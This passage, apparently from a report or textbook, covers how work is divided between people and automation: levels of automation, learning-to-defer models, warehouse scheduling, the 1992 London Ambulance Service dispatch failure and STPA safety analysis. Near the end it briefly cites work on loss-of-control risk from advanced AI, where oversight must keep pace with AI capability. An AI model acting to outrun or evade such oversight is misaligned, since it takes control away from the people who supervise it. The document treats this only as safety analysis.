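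In the ambulance service, a dispatcher who once chose crews from memory now reviews the computer's proposals. On paper the computer has taken over most of this task, but the dispatcher has acquired several new ones, such as noticing that a vehicle's position is out of date, explaining a strange assignment to an annoyed crew, and learning which kinds of call the software handles badly. The designers could not have assigned these tasks when they drew up their list, because the tasks did not yet exist.

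*The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends Bainbridge's argument beyond automation to training, procedures and design. Engineers commonly use all of these to reduce variation in what people do. The paper argues that few of these measures would work without that variation, because people have to adjust them to the situation. For example, a crew following a written procedure for loading a patient still has to adapt it to a narrow staircase.

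Those who use levels and stages have some good replies. Two years before Dekker and Woods, Parasuraman and colleagues had already written that automation changes human activity and does not merely replace it, and they made workload and skill loss their main tests for that reason. Giving up on allocation also creates a practical difficulty. A programmer has to decide whether the ambulance should leave before or after the dispatcher approves, and cannot make that decision from advice to make people and computers get along.

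Flemisch, Herzberger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Levels of Automation*, find levels of automation very valuable for engineering but not clear enough on their own for users. Users experience a set of modes, such as "computer proposes" and "computer sends", and the changes between them. People can distinguish only a limited number of modes, and confusion about the current mode has caused problems in aircraft and now in cars. Designers should therefore not offer every level that is technically possible.

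Flemisch and colleagues also describe forms of cooperation that a scale of levels cannot show. A person and a machine with different strengths can combine them on one task. If their abilities are similar, they can split the task, or they can each solve it separately and compare solutions. Comparing solutions takes longest, so it would suit planning next week's ambulance cover better than answering an emergency call.

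Levels and stages are a reasonable way to specify a design, but not to predict what the work will be like. To learn that, the service would have to watch dispatchers use a trial version.

### Matching ability, authority, control and responsibility

Choosing a level also settles who has authority, and people can end up answerable for decisions that they could not really make. Flemisch and colleagues restate a principle, first published in 2012, that ability, authority, control and responsibility should be consistent with each other. Ability here includes skill, information, tools and enough time, and control means actually influencing events. The principle turns the designers' rule about responsibility, authority and ability into a simple ordering, in which none of the three may exceed the next:

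responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

A person or computer needs both ability and authority to control a task, and a sense of responsibility gives people a reason to exercise that control. Authority over a task is also separate from authority to change who performs it. For example, a computer might be allowed to suggest that a dispatcher take over a job, but not to hand it over by itself.

Suppose an ambulance service makes the dispatcher responsible for every crew assignment. The computer selects a crew and sends it unless the dispatcher objects within 10 seconds. Properly checking the map, the crew's remaining hours and the cover left in the district takes 40 seconds. The dispatcher has the authority to stop a bad assignment but not enough time to identify one, because the ambulance leaves 30 seconds before the check is complete.

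Suppose the service removes the veto to save time but forgets to change the job description, leaving the dispatcher with responsibility but no authority. The computer sends the only nearby crew to a minor fall. The dispatcher notices that the district now has no crew available but cannot hold the crew back. Five minutes later, somebody in the same district has a cardiac arrest, and the nearest free ambulance is 14 minutes away.

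An inquiry might well blame the dispatcher, but the arrangement does damage before any inquiry. Some dispatchers will stop checking assignments they cannot change. Others will get around the rule, perhaps by telephoning a crew and asking it to report itself busy. This keeps an ambulance in the district but gives the computer false information about who is available, which makes its later assignments worse.

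The service can correct the mismatch by making the managers who set the assignment rule answer for its results, or by returning authority to the dispatcher along with enough time to use it. A sensible compromise would be to send crews automatically while another ambulance remains nearby, and to require the dispatcher's approval before the last one leaves. The dispatcher would then have few enough decisions to check each one properly.

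The ordering is a design principle, not an experimental finding. It can be difficult to apply because an operator's ability changes with fatigue, workload and the quality of the information on the screen. For example, a dispatcher who can handle ten approvals an hour may not be able to handle forty.

### What experiments have found

Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey published the main test of stages and levels, *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, in 2014. They combined 18 experiments and counted a system as more automated if it had a higher level within a stage or if its automation extended to a later stage. They compared performance in normal operation, performance after the automation failed, workload, and awareness of the situation.

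More automation clearly improved normal performance and tended to reduce workload. It also made people less aware of the situation and worse at coping with failures. This harm was most likely when automation moved from analysing information to selecting an action. In the ambulance service, that is the step from showing every crew's travel time to recommending one crew. The analysis summarised results by statistical significance, so it shows the direction of these effects but does not reliably estimate their size.

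A larger analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, followed in 2024. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone collected 106 experiments, with 370 measured effects, that were published between January 2020 and June 2023 and compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than the better of the two alone, but it did better than people alone.

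People and AI together tended to do better than people alone when people were better at the task, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In an experiment on classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. In one on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. People who are better at a task are probably also better at telling when to ignore the computer. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision, and combinations did better on tasks that involved creating something.

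Both analyses are now mainly of historical value. The 2014 experiments predate modern AI, and the AI systems in the 2024 analysis were much weaker than those of late 2026. Most of the newer experiments also gave a person advice on a single decision. Only three divided a task in advance between the person and the AI, as a semi-automated factory or dispatch service does. If the pattern holds, though, better AI will make routine human approval harder to justify on accuracy alone, although a service may still want it because somebody must have the authority to refuse.

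Recent work has moved toward dividing authority job by job. In *Do We Have the Knowledge We Need?*, Marx, Maia Avelino and colleagues (2026) propose that an orchestrator, either a person or an AI, choose between human, mixed and machine control. The choice depends on whether the job is routine, how serious a mistake would be, how clear the goal is and how many solutions are possible. It also depends on what the firm has recorded, including past data, facts about its products, rules and step-by-step procedures.

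They apply this to two manufacturing decisions. An AI can inspect the paint on car parts by itself, because the firm has thousands of past examples, the answer is either accept or reject, and mistakes cost little. When a new type of part arrives, the AI still inspects and sorts, but a person checks its work. Choosing the site of a new factory is a rare decision with expensive consequences, so the AI screens possible locations and challenges the managers' reasoning, but people make the decision.

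Marx and colleagues also suggest occasionally returning work to people even when a machine could do all of it, so that they keep the skill to step in. Bainbridge similarly advised some manual control in every shift. The 2026 paper is a proposal with two illustrations and no experiment, so it does not establish that firms would divide work better this way. The proposal also relies on the AI detecting when it lacks the knowledge for a job and requesting help, which a paint inspection system would not do if it accepted a new kind of defect with high confidence.

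## How algorithms assign tasks to people and machines

After a firm divides functions between people and machines, some tasks usually remain that either could do, and software can assign each one. MHW Magazine's *BlueBotics brings forklifts and warehouse robots under one control system* describes one example, a dispatch program for warehouses with both manual forklifts and mobile robots. The program, announced in November 2026, tracks both kinds of vehicle and gives each job to whichever is best placed to do it. Drivers use a screen in the cab to show that they are free and to accept jobs. BlueBotics, the Swiss company behind the program, expects it to reduce unnecessary journeys, but the article gives no measurements.

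### The assignment problem

Mathematicians call the basic version of this choice the assignment problem. Each worker or machine gets exactly one task, and the aim is the lowest total cost. If c_ij is the cost of giving task j to worker or machine i, and x_ij is 1 when i gets j and 0 otherwise, the problem is:

minimise Σ c_ij x_ij, where Σ_j x_ij = 1 for every i and Σ_i x_ij = 1 for every j

Suppose two workers and a robot share three tasks, and the cost is the number of minutes each would take.

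| | Task A | Task B | Task C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Worker 2 | 5 | 4 | 8 |
| Robot | 2 | 8 | 5 |

The best plan gives A to worker 1, B to worker 2 and C to the robot, for a total of 13 minutes of work. A hurried manager might instead give A to the robot, because it is fastest at that task, and C to worker 1. This would raise the total to 15 minutes, because the robot saves only two minutes over worker 1 on A but four on C.

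There are six ways to assign three tasks to three people or machines, one task each, and a person can check them all by hand. With ten of each, there are 3,628,800 ways, but since the 1950s mathematicians have had methods that find the best one without listing them all.

Now suppose task A is a heavy lift, and the manager adds 4 to its cost for either person. The table shows all six plans with and without this added cost. The last column gives the time until the last task is finished if everybody starts together.

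| Worker 1 | Worker 2 | Robot | Total cost | Total with lifting charge | Finishing time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | C | 13 | 17 | 5 |
| C | B | A | 15 | 15 | 9 |
| B | A | C | 16 | 20 | 6 |
| B | C | A | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| A | C | B | 20 | 24 | 8 |
| C | A | B | 22 | 26 | 9 |

With the charge, the best plan has a total cost of 15 and gives the lift to the robot. Without it, the algorithm treats a lift that could injure someone's back the same as four minutes of sorting envelopes. It accounts for a hazard only if somebody includes it in the costs, and the charge must be large enough to change the plan. A charge of 1 would raise the original plan's cost to 14, still below 15, so worker 1 would keep the lift.

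A fixed charge also misses the effect of repetition, because it is the same for the hundredth lift of a shift as for the first. The firm can instead forbid the algorithm to give task A to a person. This rule works like an interlock, and nobody has to guess the right charge.

### Deadlines and shared space

The plan in which neither worker lifts takes nine minutes, because worker 1 is slow at C. If a truck leaves in seven minutes, only two of the six plans finish in time, and both require a person to lift, so the penalty for lifting can no longer prevent it.

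The manager could drop the rule that each person and machine gets exactly one task. The robot could then do A and C in seven minutes while worker 2 does B and worker 1 is free for other work. This takes only 11 minutes of work in total, and no person has to lift. But if the truck leaves in six minutes, a person has to lift again.

Shared space also affects which plan is best. Suppose A and C happen at the same bench, and the robot must stand still while a person is there. The original 13-minute plan then takes nine minutes to finish instead of five, because worker 1 and the robot have to take turns. Giving both tasks to the robot still takes seven minutes, so it is now faster than the original plan.

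To handle this, the scheduler needs start times as well as assignments. If s_A and s_C are the start times in the original plan, it has to satisfy one of two conditions:

s_A + 4 ≤ s_C or s_C + 5 ≤ s_A

Each either-or condition can double the number of cases to consider, so twenty conditions can produce more than a million cases. Schedulers for large factories therefore often use a good plan that can be found quickly, even if it isn't the best one. They also have to replan whenever a task takes longer than expected, which happens often when people do some of the work.

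### Giving the algorithm authority over the schedule

An algorithm can suggest a schedule or impose one. In *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human–Robot Teams* (2015), Matthew Gombolay and colleagues at MIT compared three ways of dividing scheduling decisions between a person and a robot. Each participant worked with another person and a robot on a small assembly job. Some participants assigned all the tasks, some chose their own tasks and left the rest to the robot's scheduling algorithm, and others let the algorithm assign everything.

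The algorithm did better than the participants, whether it had part or all of the scheduling authority, and participants preferred to give it control. They still valued human teammates more than the robot. When a robot was on the team, participants who did the scheduling tended to give themselves too much of the work, which may be one reason their schedules were worse.

In *Computational Design of Mixed-Initiative Human–Robot Teaming That Considers Human Factors* (2017), Gombolay and other colleagues found that participants knew less about what their team was doing when the robot had more control over the schedule. The teams that run most smoothly may therefore be the least prepared to continue without the scheduler. Participants also liked a robot that considered which tasks they preferred, but they did not want to stand idle to get those tasks.

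These were short laboratory jobs, and nobody's pay or position depended on them. Someone who is happy to let a robot plan an afternoon's assembly may feel differently about software that plans every shift and gives workers no way to challenge its decisions.

A scheduler can let workers overrule some of its assignments. In *A Unified Architecture for Dynamic Role Allocation and Collaborative Task Planning* (2023), a worker can reject an assigned action, which then goes to the robot. This lets people correct the scheduler's estimates. For example, a worker with a sore shoulder can refuse a lift that the scheduler rated as suitable for them, provided the robot can do it.

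### Learning to defer

In the examples so far, the scheduler was given the costs in advance. For a judgement such as reading an X-ray, it has to estimate whether a person or a machine is more likely to be right about each case. One approach, called learning to defer, trains a model to decide whether to answer each case itself or pass it to a person.

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) introduced the term "learning to defer" in *Predict Responsibly*. An older method, rejection learning, let a model decline cases for a fixed penalty, regardless of who received them. Madras and colleagues showed that this makes sense only if the person is equally good at every case. In their example, a model is bad at recognising melanomas without pigment and would normally pass these to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer despite its low confidence.

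Training works by reducing a loss function, a formula for how costly the system's mistakes are. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give a simple version that counts wrong answers:

L(h, r) = E[(1 − r(x)) · 1{h(x) ≠ y} + r(x) · 1{m ≠ y}]

Here x is the case, y is the right answer, h(x) is the model's answer and m is the person's. The value of r(x) is 0 if the model answers and 1 if it defers to the person. The expression 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over all cases. The system therefore loses a point for each wrong answer, whether the model or the person gave it.

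The best rule follows directly. Answering costs, on average, the model's chance of being wrong, and deferring costs the person's chance of being wrong. If asking the person also costs c, the model should defer when:

P(person is right) − c ≥ P(model is right)

Suppose a model inspects castings and can defer to a human inspector. On scratches, the model is right 80 per cent of the time and the inspector 95 per cent, so the model should defer if there is no penalty for deferring. If the penalty is 0.2, the model should decide for itself, because 0.95 − 0.2 = 0.75, which is less than 0.8. On hairline cracks, the model is right 60 per cent of the time and the inspector 55 per cent, so the model should decide for itself even if there is no penalty.

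The loss is hard to minimise directly because it jumps between 0 and 1. Mozannar and Sontag replace it with a smooth one that treats "defer" as one more possible answer:

L_CE = −log p(y) − 1{m = y} · log p(defer)

The first term makes the correct answer more probable, and the second makes deferring more probable on cases that the person got right. They proved that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, training with these two terms leads to the same rule as the original loss.

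Training a model to answer and to defer at the same time also lets a limited model be trained to focus on cases where the person is weak. With 2,000 training images and a simulated expert, the combined system was right 70.12 per cent of the time, compared with 62.33 per cent for a system that trained separate models of its own confidence and the expert's.

Madras and colleagues tested systems in which a model decides some cases and defers the rest to a decision-maker. They used records of criminal defendants and patients, and simulated a decision-maker who had extra information but was unreliable about some groups of people. Although this decision-maker was less accurate overall than the model, the best systems were more accurate than either alone, because they deferred more cases from the groups that the decision-maker judged well.

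### When the people are busy

A rule that doesn't penalize asking a person can use a lot of human time. Another of Mozannar and Sontag's tests used labels that paid online workers had given to photographs. Their system was right 96.29 per cent of the time and sent 48 per cent of the images to the person. The separate-confidence system was right 95.09 per cent of the time and sent 21 per cent. Whether the extra 1.2 percentage points of accuracy justify more than twice the human work depends on how serious a mistake is.

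Delays add to the burden of human review. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) study a language model that can send queries to a queue for human experts. Their simulations assign a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for an expert review, and 0.03 for each round a query waits. A new query arrives every round, but the experts finish a review in only 35 per cent of rounds.

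Take the last query of a session. If four others are already waiting, it will wait about 13 rounds on average, at a cost of 0.40. With the review, asking costs 0.65. The system should therefore ask only if the model is more than 65 per cent likely to be wrong. The same calculation gives these limits for other queues:

| Queries already waiting | Ask an expert if the model's chance of being right is below |
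|---|---|
| 0 | 69% |
| 2 | 52% |
| 4 | 35% |
| 6 | 18% |

Earlier in a session the limits are lower still, because each query sent to the experts also delays later ones. This is efficient on average, but two identical queries can be treated differently depending on the time of day. In a hospital, a case that would have gone to a doctor at nine might get only the model's answer at eleven. If this is unacceptable, the service has to hire more experts or always send certain cases to them, however long the queue is.

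The system also has to estimate how reliable the model is, and it gets data on this only from cases it sends to an expert. If the model happens to get the first few queries of some kind right, the system may stop sending that kind to the expert and never get the data to correct its estimate. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by starting from a pessimistic estimate of the model's accuracy, so that the system consults the expert more often until it has enough evidence.

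The model's own confidence is a poor substitute for this evidence. Saketos and colleagues had two small language models answer each medical exam question 20 times and counted how often the answers agreed. When all 20 agreed, one model was right 79 per cent of the time and the other 68 per cent. On these questions, a system that accepted the agreement score as accurate had 20 to 65 times as much avoidable cost as their best method. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but a system still can't find the remaining ones if it never checks the answers it accepts.

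Saketos and colleagues assume that the experts are always right. Most services have to estimate how good their people are too.

### Wrong estimates of human skill

Learning to defer usually starts from past data on a person's answers and assumes the person's skill is fixed. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) notes that most earlier work covers one model and one human, and learns the rule for assigning tasks before the system goes into use. It proposes learning each worker's or model's ability while the system is in use, within long-run limits on how much work each can take.

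Skill changes even within a day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.74 per cent in the early morning to 71.70 per cent in the late morning. A system that uses the daily average will send radiologists too few cases early on and too many later.

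Mou and colleagues trained a model that accounts for time and the person's recent record. They tested it on image labelling by replaying the real answers of three people whose accuracy had changed during a session. Accuracy was 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points higher than with ordinary learning to defer, though the smallest gain could have been due to chance. Most of the improvement came from learning the usual pattern of the session. Feedback on recent answers was more useful when the person departed from that pattern.

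They also tested the methods on chest X-rays, with a simulated radiologist who tired over the working week. The new method again did better, but they had exaggerated the tiredness to make the methods easier to compare, so the result is a poor guide to the gain in a real hospital.

Time of day is only a rough measure of tiredness. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models tiredness using the number of cases a person has already handled, and sets lower and upper limits on the person's share of the work. In this model, each assignment can affect how well the person handles the next. The lower limit could also keep people in practice, as Bainbridge recommended.

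People get better at tasks with practice, as well as getting tired. *Human-Robot Team Coordination with Dynamic and Latent Human Task Proficiencies* (2020) describes a scheduler that accounts for this improvement. If a scheduler always gives a task to the person who has been fastest so far, a slower colleague who would have overtaken them after ten attempts never gets the practice. In an experiment with 90 people, teams worked more efficiently and smoothly with schedules that consistently included a variety of tasks than with schedules that optimized only for the short term.

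The records can be misleading. A person who receives only cases that are difficult for the model will probably make more mistakes than a colleague who gets a mixture. If the scheduler doesn't allow for difficulty, it will rate the first person as less skilled. If it then stops sending that person cases, it gets no new answers to correct the rating with. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally deferring a case to a tired expert just to check whether they have recovered.

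Even good estimates of skill do not guarantee fair results. Mozannar and Sontag simulated a moderator who checked posts for hate speech and offensive language, and measured how much more often harmless posts were wrongly flagged if they were in African-American English. The gap was 3 percentage points for the moderator and 22.6 for the model, but 44.9 for a system that assigned each post to one or the other by comparing their confidence. This can happen if the model keeps the posts it most often flags wrongly and sends the rest to the fairer moderator. Separate tests of the person and the model would miss this bias, so a firm has to test the whole system.

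Managers could also discipline workers using detailed records of when each one makes mistakes. Mou and colleagues warn of this and want firms to use such records only to decide whether to defer.

### Experiments on AI that delegates to people

Most research on learning to defer uses simulated people, and real people may behave differently when software assigns their work. Fügener, Grahl, Gupta and Ketter tested this in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (2022). People and an AI classified images, and the AI was better at it. The two together did better than the AI alone when the AI could pass images to people, even people who were not very good at the task, but not when people could pass images to the AI.

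The people did not seem to dislike the AI. They tried to keep the images they thought they could classify and delegate the rest, but they were bad at judging which ones they could classify. This is a good argument for letting software decide who handles each task in work of this kind. The argument is weaker when people know something the software doesn't, such as that a caller sounds drunk or a pallet is about to collapse.

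In *Human-AI Collaboration*, Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023) studied how people feel about receiving work from an AI. In their experiment with 196 participants, delegation by the AI improved both performance and satisfaction, whether or not participants knew about it. The improvement seems to come from participants' greater confidence in their ability to do the task, which is plausible because a well-trained model passes people cases that suit them.

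In many jobs, easy cases give workers some rest. A brief experiment can't show how someone feels after a year of getting only the cases a machine can't handle.

### Amazon's scheduling system

BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* describes a 2026 Business Insider report that managers in Amazon warehouses were resisting a new AI system for deciding how many people should work where. Managers repeatedly overrode the system's recommendations, found loopholes to add staff hours, and asked their superiors to switch off the staffing controls.

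The managers feared that the system would leave their areas with too few people to keep up. Some complained that it did not account for urgency and moved workers away from places that needed them. One complained that it ignored workers' individual strengths. In terms of the assignment problem, these managers thought the costs were wrong because they left out factors such as a late truck or a slow packer.

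According to BGR, Amazon concluded that the recommendations could not bring the expected benefits if managers overrode them, and it plans stricter controls to reduce manual changes. Its spokespeople said that the story reflected the experiences of only a few managers.

Both explanations could be true, but the overrides make them hard to test. Suppose the system recommends 20 people for a packing area, the manager adds four, and the area finishes on time. Twenty people might have been enough, or the shipment might have missed its truck. Nobody finds out, just as a deferring system gets no feedback on whether an answer it accepted was wrong. Amazon could learn more by following the recommendations on some randomly chosen shifts and comparing the results. It could also ask managers to record a reason for each override, which would show what the costs leave out.

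Stricter controls alone would not add the missing information. They could also make managers responsible for late shipments without letting them add the people they think they need. Flemisch and colleagues warn against this mismatch between responsibility and authority.

Amazon has also tested software that moves people during a shift. Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026), again drawing on Business Insider, describes a tool called Full Facility Load Balancing, which checks staffing about every three minutes and identifies workers who could move from overstaffed areas to busier ones. BGR does not name the system that managers resisted, so the tool may or may not be part of it.

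Internal documents projected that the tool could save nearly 7 million hours of labour and $193 million a year. Amazon says the figures are inaccurate and came from hypothetical models, and that managers stay in charge. The projection works out at about $28 for each hour saved, so it seems to include little besides the value of labour time. But moving workers also takes time. If a worker needs five minutes to walk to another area, software that checks every three minutes could send them somewhere else before they arrive, unless its designers have added a penalty for each move.

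## When the controller loses track of people or stops working

Software that moves warehouse workers every few minutes has to track where they are. A controller's process model is its internal picture of the people, machines and work it directs. According to Thomas (2018), an engineer at MIT, this model contains the current state of the system, the ways that state can change, and the relationships that must hold between the system's parts. In an ambulance service, the current state might include vehicle 12 taking a patient to hospital. The computer also needs rules that the vehicle becomes available once the crew hands the patient over, and that one vehicle can't attend two emergencies at once.

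The controller chooses its commands from this picture, so even a very good assignment algorithm can send the wrong ambulance if the picture is wrong. Feedback keeps the picture up to date, and much of it comes from the same crews that carry out the computer's orders. They often have to report while they work, and a crew carrying a patient downstairs has to attend to the patient before pressing a button.

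### London, 26 and 27 October 1992

The London Ambulance Service introduced a computer dispatch system that depended heavily on such reports, and the service broke down within hours. South West Thames Regional Health Authority, which managed the service, asked an ambulance chief executive, a computer auditor and an industrial conciliator to investigate. Their findings are in the authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993).

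The service covered about 600 square miles and received 1,300 to 1,600 emergency calls a day. Under the old system, staff wrote each call on a form and put it on a conveyor belt. A colleague at the other end looked for duplicates and passed the form to the allocator for one of three divisions. The allocator chose an ambulance using notes on each vehicle's position and status, and somebody then telephoned the ambulance station or radioed the crew. National standards allowed three minutes for the whole process.

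Managers wanted a computer to do most of the dispatching, which was more automation than any other British emergency service had tried. A tracking system reported where each vehicle was, and crews pressed buttons on a terminal in the vehicle to report each stage of a job. The computer then proposed the nearest available ambulance. If that ambulance could arrive within 11 minutes, the person who had answered the call could send it. An allocator had to choose an ambulance only when none could arrive in that time.

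During partial trials earlier in 1992, the computer's information about crews and vehicles was often wrong. Crews forgot to press a button during a difficult emergency, or pressed it where there was no radio coverage. At shift changes, so many crews logged on at once that the radio channels clogged and reports arrived late. Some crews took a different vehicle from the one the computer had assigned. The software also failed to identify every 53rd vehicle in the fleet because of an error in a formula.

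These errors did limited harm while people could correct them. Staff had a printed copy of each call, and each division's allocator worked with a radio operator and a dispatcher. They could update a vehicle's status by hand and overrule a bad proposal.

At 7 a.m. on 26 October, the service removed most of this protection. The control room stopped using paper, began to treat London as one area, and used only the ambulances that the computer proposed. Managers separated the allocators from the radio operators and told staff to keep voice contact to a minimum. The software was the same as in the weeks before, with 81 unresolved problems on the project's list. The service itself classed two of them as faults that severely degrade the service.

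### How missing reports led to more missing reports

Suppose an ambulance crew leaves a hospital and presses "available" where there is no radio coverage. The computer still lists the crew as busy. When a call comes in from two streets away, the computer proposes an ambulance that is 10 minutes away. The caller soon rings again to ask where the ambulance is, and a hurried call-taker enters this as a new emergency. The computer then sends a second ambulance to the same address, and neither ambulance is free for the next patient.

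The inquiry found errors like these on 26 October. Staff could cope early in the morning, when there were few calls. The number of wrong positions and statuses rose as emergencies increased, and allocators in the rearranged room were less able to spot them.

The computer also produced exception messages when something did not fit its records, such as a crew taking the wrong vehicle, and someone had to resolve each one by hand. Unresolved messages generated more messages. The growing queue slowed the computer, and older messages scrolled off the top of the screen, so staff easily missed them. If a crew had not reported every stage of a job in the right order, the computer put the call back on the waiting list even though the call already had an ambulance. At one point staff cleared the exception queue to speed up the system, which probably left more emergencies without an ambulance.

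Allocators looking for a free crew added to the shortage. Once an allocator clicked on a vehicle, nobody else could assign it, so it was out of use while the allocator tried to contact the crew.

Callers who rang back to ask about late ambulances tied up the telephone lines, and the average wait for an answer peaked at around 10 minutes. Crews arrived late and faced the public's reaction. The inquiry thought their frustration may have made them less likely to press the buttons correctly and more likely to take a different vehicle, which would have made the computer's information even less accurate.

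A simple calculation helps to explain why the service could cope at first and then suddenly could not. Suppose each wrong record leads, on average, to k more wrong records. If k is less than 1, the total is:

total errors = initial errors ÷ (1 − k)

| Further errors caused by each error (k) | Total from 10 initial errors |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12.5 |
| 0.5 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 100 |
| 1 or more | Grows until something else stops it |

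Staff keep k low by noticing and correcting errors. On 26 October they had less chance to do this as the workload was rising, and both changes raise k. The inquiry did not measure k, so the numbers are only an illustration.

Limiting voice contact reduced radio traffic, so more of the computer's orders reached the crews. But with so little talking, wrong and duplicate assignments went uncorrected.

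The service carried fewer emergency patients on each of the two days than the October average, and after allowing for repeat calls it received only about 6 per cent more calls than normal, although managers had suggested that the days were unusually busy. The inquiry found only circumstantial evidence that crews had deliberately misused the system, for which managers had constantly blamed them, and thought such misuse was probably no greater a problem than failed radio transmissions. The computer did what its designers had intended and did not break down on either day, but they had designed it to need almost perfect information.

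*Safety failure*, a page on a University of Cambridge website, reports the common belief that the London failures led to about 20 deaths. The inquiry noted that no coroner's court had concluded that a late ambulance caused a patient's death. That is a good reason not to repeat the figure as fact, but it does not prove that nobody died because of a delay. The inquiry reported only a few months after the failure, and a delay can contribute to a death without a coroner ruling on it.

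### The crash of 4 November

On the afternoon of 27 October the control room went back to using both computer and paper. Staff entered calls on the computer, printed them and contacted the station nearest the emergency, which could choose the crew to send. The computer then passed on the order. This worked reasonably well for a week.

Shortly after 2 a.m. on 4 November, the computer slowed down and then locked up. About three weeks earlier, a programmer had accidentally left in some code that used a little of the server's memory for every ambulance order and never released it, and eventually the memory ran out. Staff restarted their workstations, as the supplier had told them to, but this did not help.

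A standby server should have taken over but didn't. The supplier had set it up for the paperless system, and the printers were added later, supposedly as a temporary measure. Nobody had tested whether the server would take over while the service was using them.

Staff listened to recordings of the calls to make sure they had not lost any, then switched to paper, radio and telephone. Disruption was small because few people call ambulances at that hour. Staff had also been using paper for the previous week, and stations were again choosing their own crews, which probably helped. The crash therefore did much less harm than the two days when the computer kept running with wrong data. Everyone could see that the computer had stopped, but the wrong assignments on 26 October were hard to spot.

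### Looking for unsafe commands before an accident

Many safety methods look for parts that could break. Nancy Leveson of MIT developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to also look for accidents in which every part works as designed. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft unfolded its legs, sensors in them produced a false landing signal. The software's process model then showed the spacecraft on the ground, so the software shut down the engines while the spacecraft was still 40 metres up. The engineers knew that the sensors could produce false signals, but nobody had included this in the software's requirements.

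An analyst using STPA first lists the losses to prevent, such as a patient's death, and then the hazards. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if other conditions are bad enough. "An emergency call has no ambulance on its way" is a hazard, because the patient may be in cardiac arrest. A broken radio is only a possible cause of that hazard. The analyst reverses each hazard to get a safety constraint, such as "every emergency call must have an ambulance on its way."

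The analyst then draws a diagram of who commands whom and what feedback each gets. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) explains that people can appear anywhere in such a diagram, including as sensors. The diagram can therefore represent an ambulance crew that both follows orders and reports on its progress.

Next, the analyst examines each command. *Intro to Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)* (Thomas, 2024) lists four ways a command can be unsafe. The table applies them to the order "Vehicle 12, go to 8 Mill Lane".

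| Problem | What happens | How a wrong process model could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | No ambulance receives an order | The computer lists the call as a duplicate |
| Wrong | Vehicle 12 receives the order while carrying another patient | The computer lists vehicle 12 as available |
| Badly timed | The order goes out 15 minutes late | The computer lists every nearby vehicle as busy |
| Stopped too soon or held too long | The computer ends the job before the crew arrives, or keeps vehicle 12 reserved afterwards | The crew pressed the wrong button, or its report got lost |

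The last row is easiest to understand for continuous commands such as braking. A dispatch order is a single message, but it starts an assignment that lasts until the crew is free again, and the assignment can be too short or too long.

Finally, the analyst looks for reasons each problem might occur and reasons a crew might not carry out a good order. The analyst then turns the results into design requirements. For example, if a crew has not confirmed its status for 10 minutes, the computer might have to ask a radio operator to check on the crew before assigning it to a call. To prevent missing orders, the computer might have to keep each call on the list until a crew reports that it has finished.

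The second requirement could cause trouble even though it seems sensible, because the London computer did something similar and its waiting list filled up with calls that already had an ambulance. The analyst therefore has to consider what each new rule will do when reports are missing. Knowing the work matters here too, because somebody who has never met an ambulance crew might not guess that crews swap vehicles.

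Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the accident scenarios those methods found, and many more, at a lower cost. They are not neutral, and a longer list of scenarios does not necessarily prevent more accidents. But the method directs attention to late and missing feedback, which the London project team had largely overlooked.

### STPA for people working with automation

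Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*, used a version of STPA that focuses on coordination to study a Norwegian defence course in which trainees managed up to three drones. One trainee assigned missions, another looked after the vehicles, and they swapped roles. During swaps, trainees sometimes couldn't tell whether a message was an order or a suggestion from an equal, which delayed the work. Frequent alerts sometimes overwhelmed them. They were also unsure which sensors the drones would prioritise and whether a drone would continue its task.

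The computer in London had poor information about the people, whereas people on the drone course lacked a clear understanding of the machines and of each other's authority. Stensrud and colleagues suggest that the screen should make each person's command authority clearer. Their most detailed analysis covers one training session, so it doesn't establish how common such confusion is.

Wataru Suzuki's 2025 MIT thesis applied STPA to planned semi-automatic trains on the Tokaido Shinkansen, a Japanese high-speed line. In one scenario, a spoken instruction conflicts with a signal, and the driver reacts late because it is unclear which to follow. Asking people for more reports helps only if someone reads them. Another 2025 MIT report, on health computer systems at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, found that feedback often arrived late or went unused.

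Engineers can also use STPA to decide who should do what. In *Designing Safe Highly Automated Human-Machine Systems Using an Stpa-Based Approach*, Poh, Leveson and Copeland (2025) first worked out what has to be controlled to fly an advanced rotorcraft safely, then compared ways of dividing those responsibilities between the pilot and the automation.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies the method to the most advanced AI systems. One of its constraints is that safeguards and oversight must always match or exceed the AI's actual capabilities and autonomy. Meeting this constraint depends partly on keeping a process model up to date, because supervisors who rely on tests of an older version may misunderstand the system they now supervise.

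### One flight plan that stopped two computers

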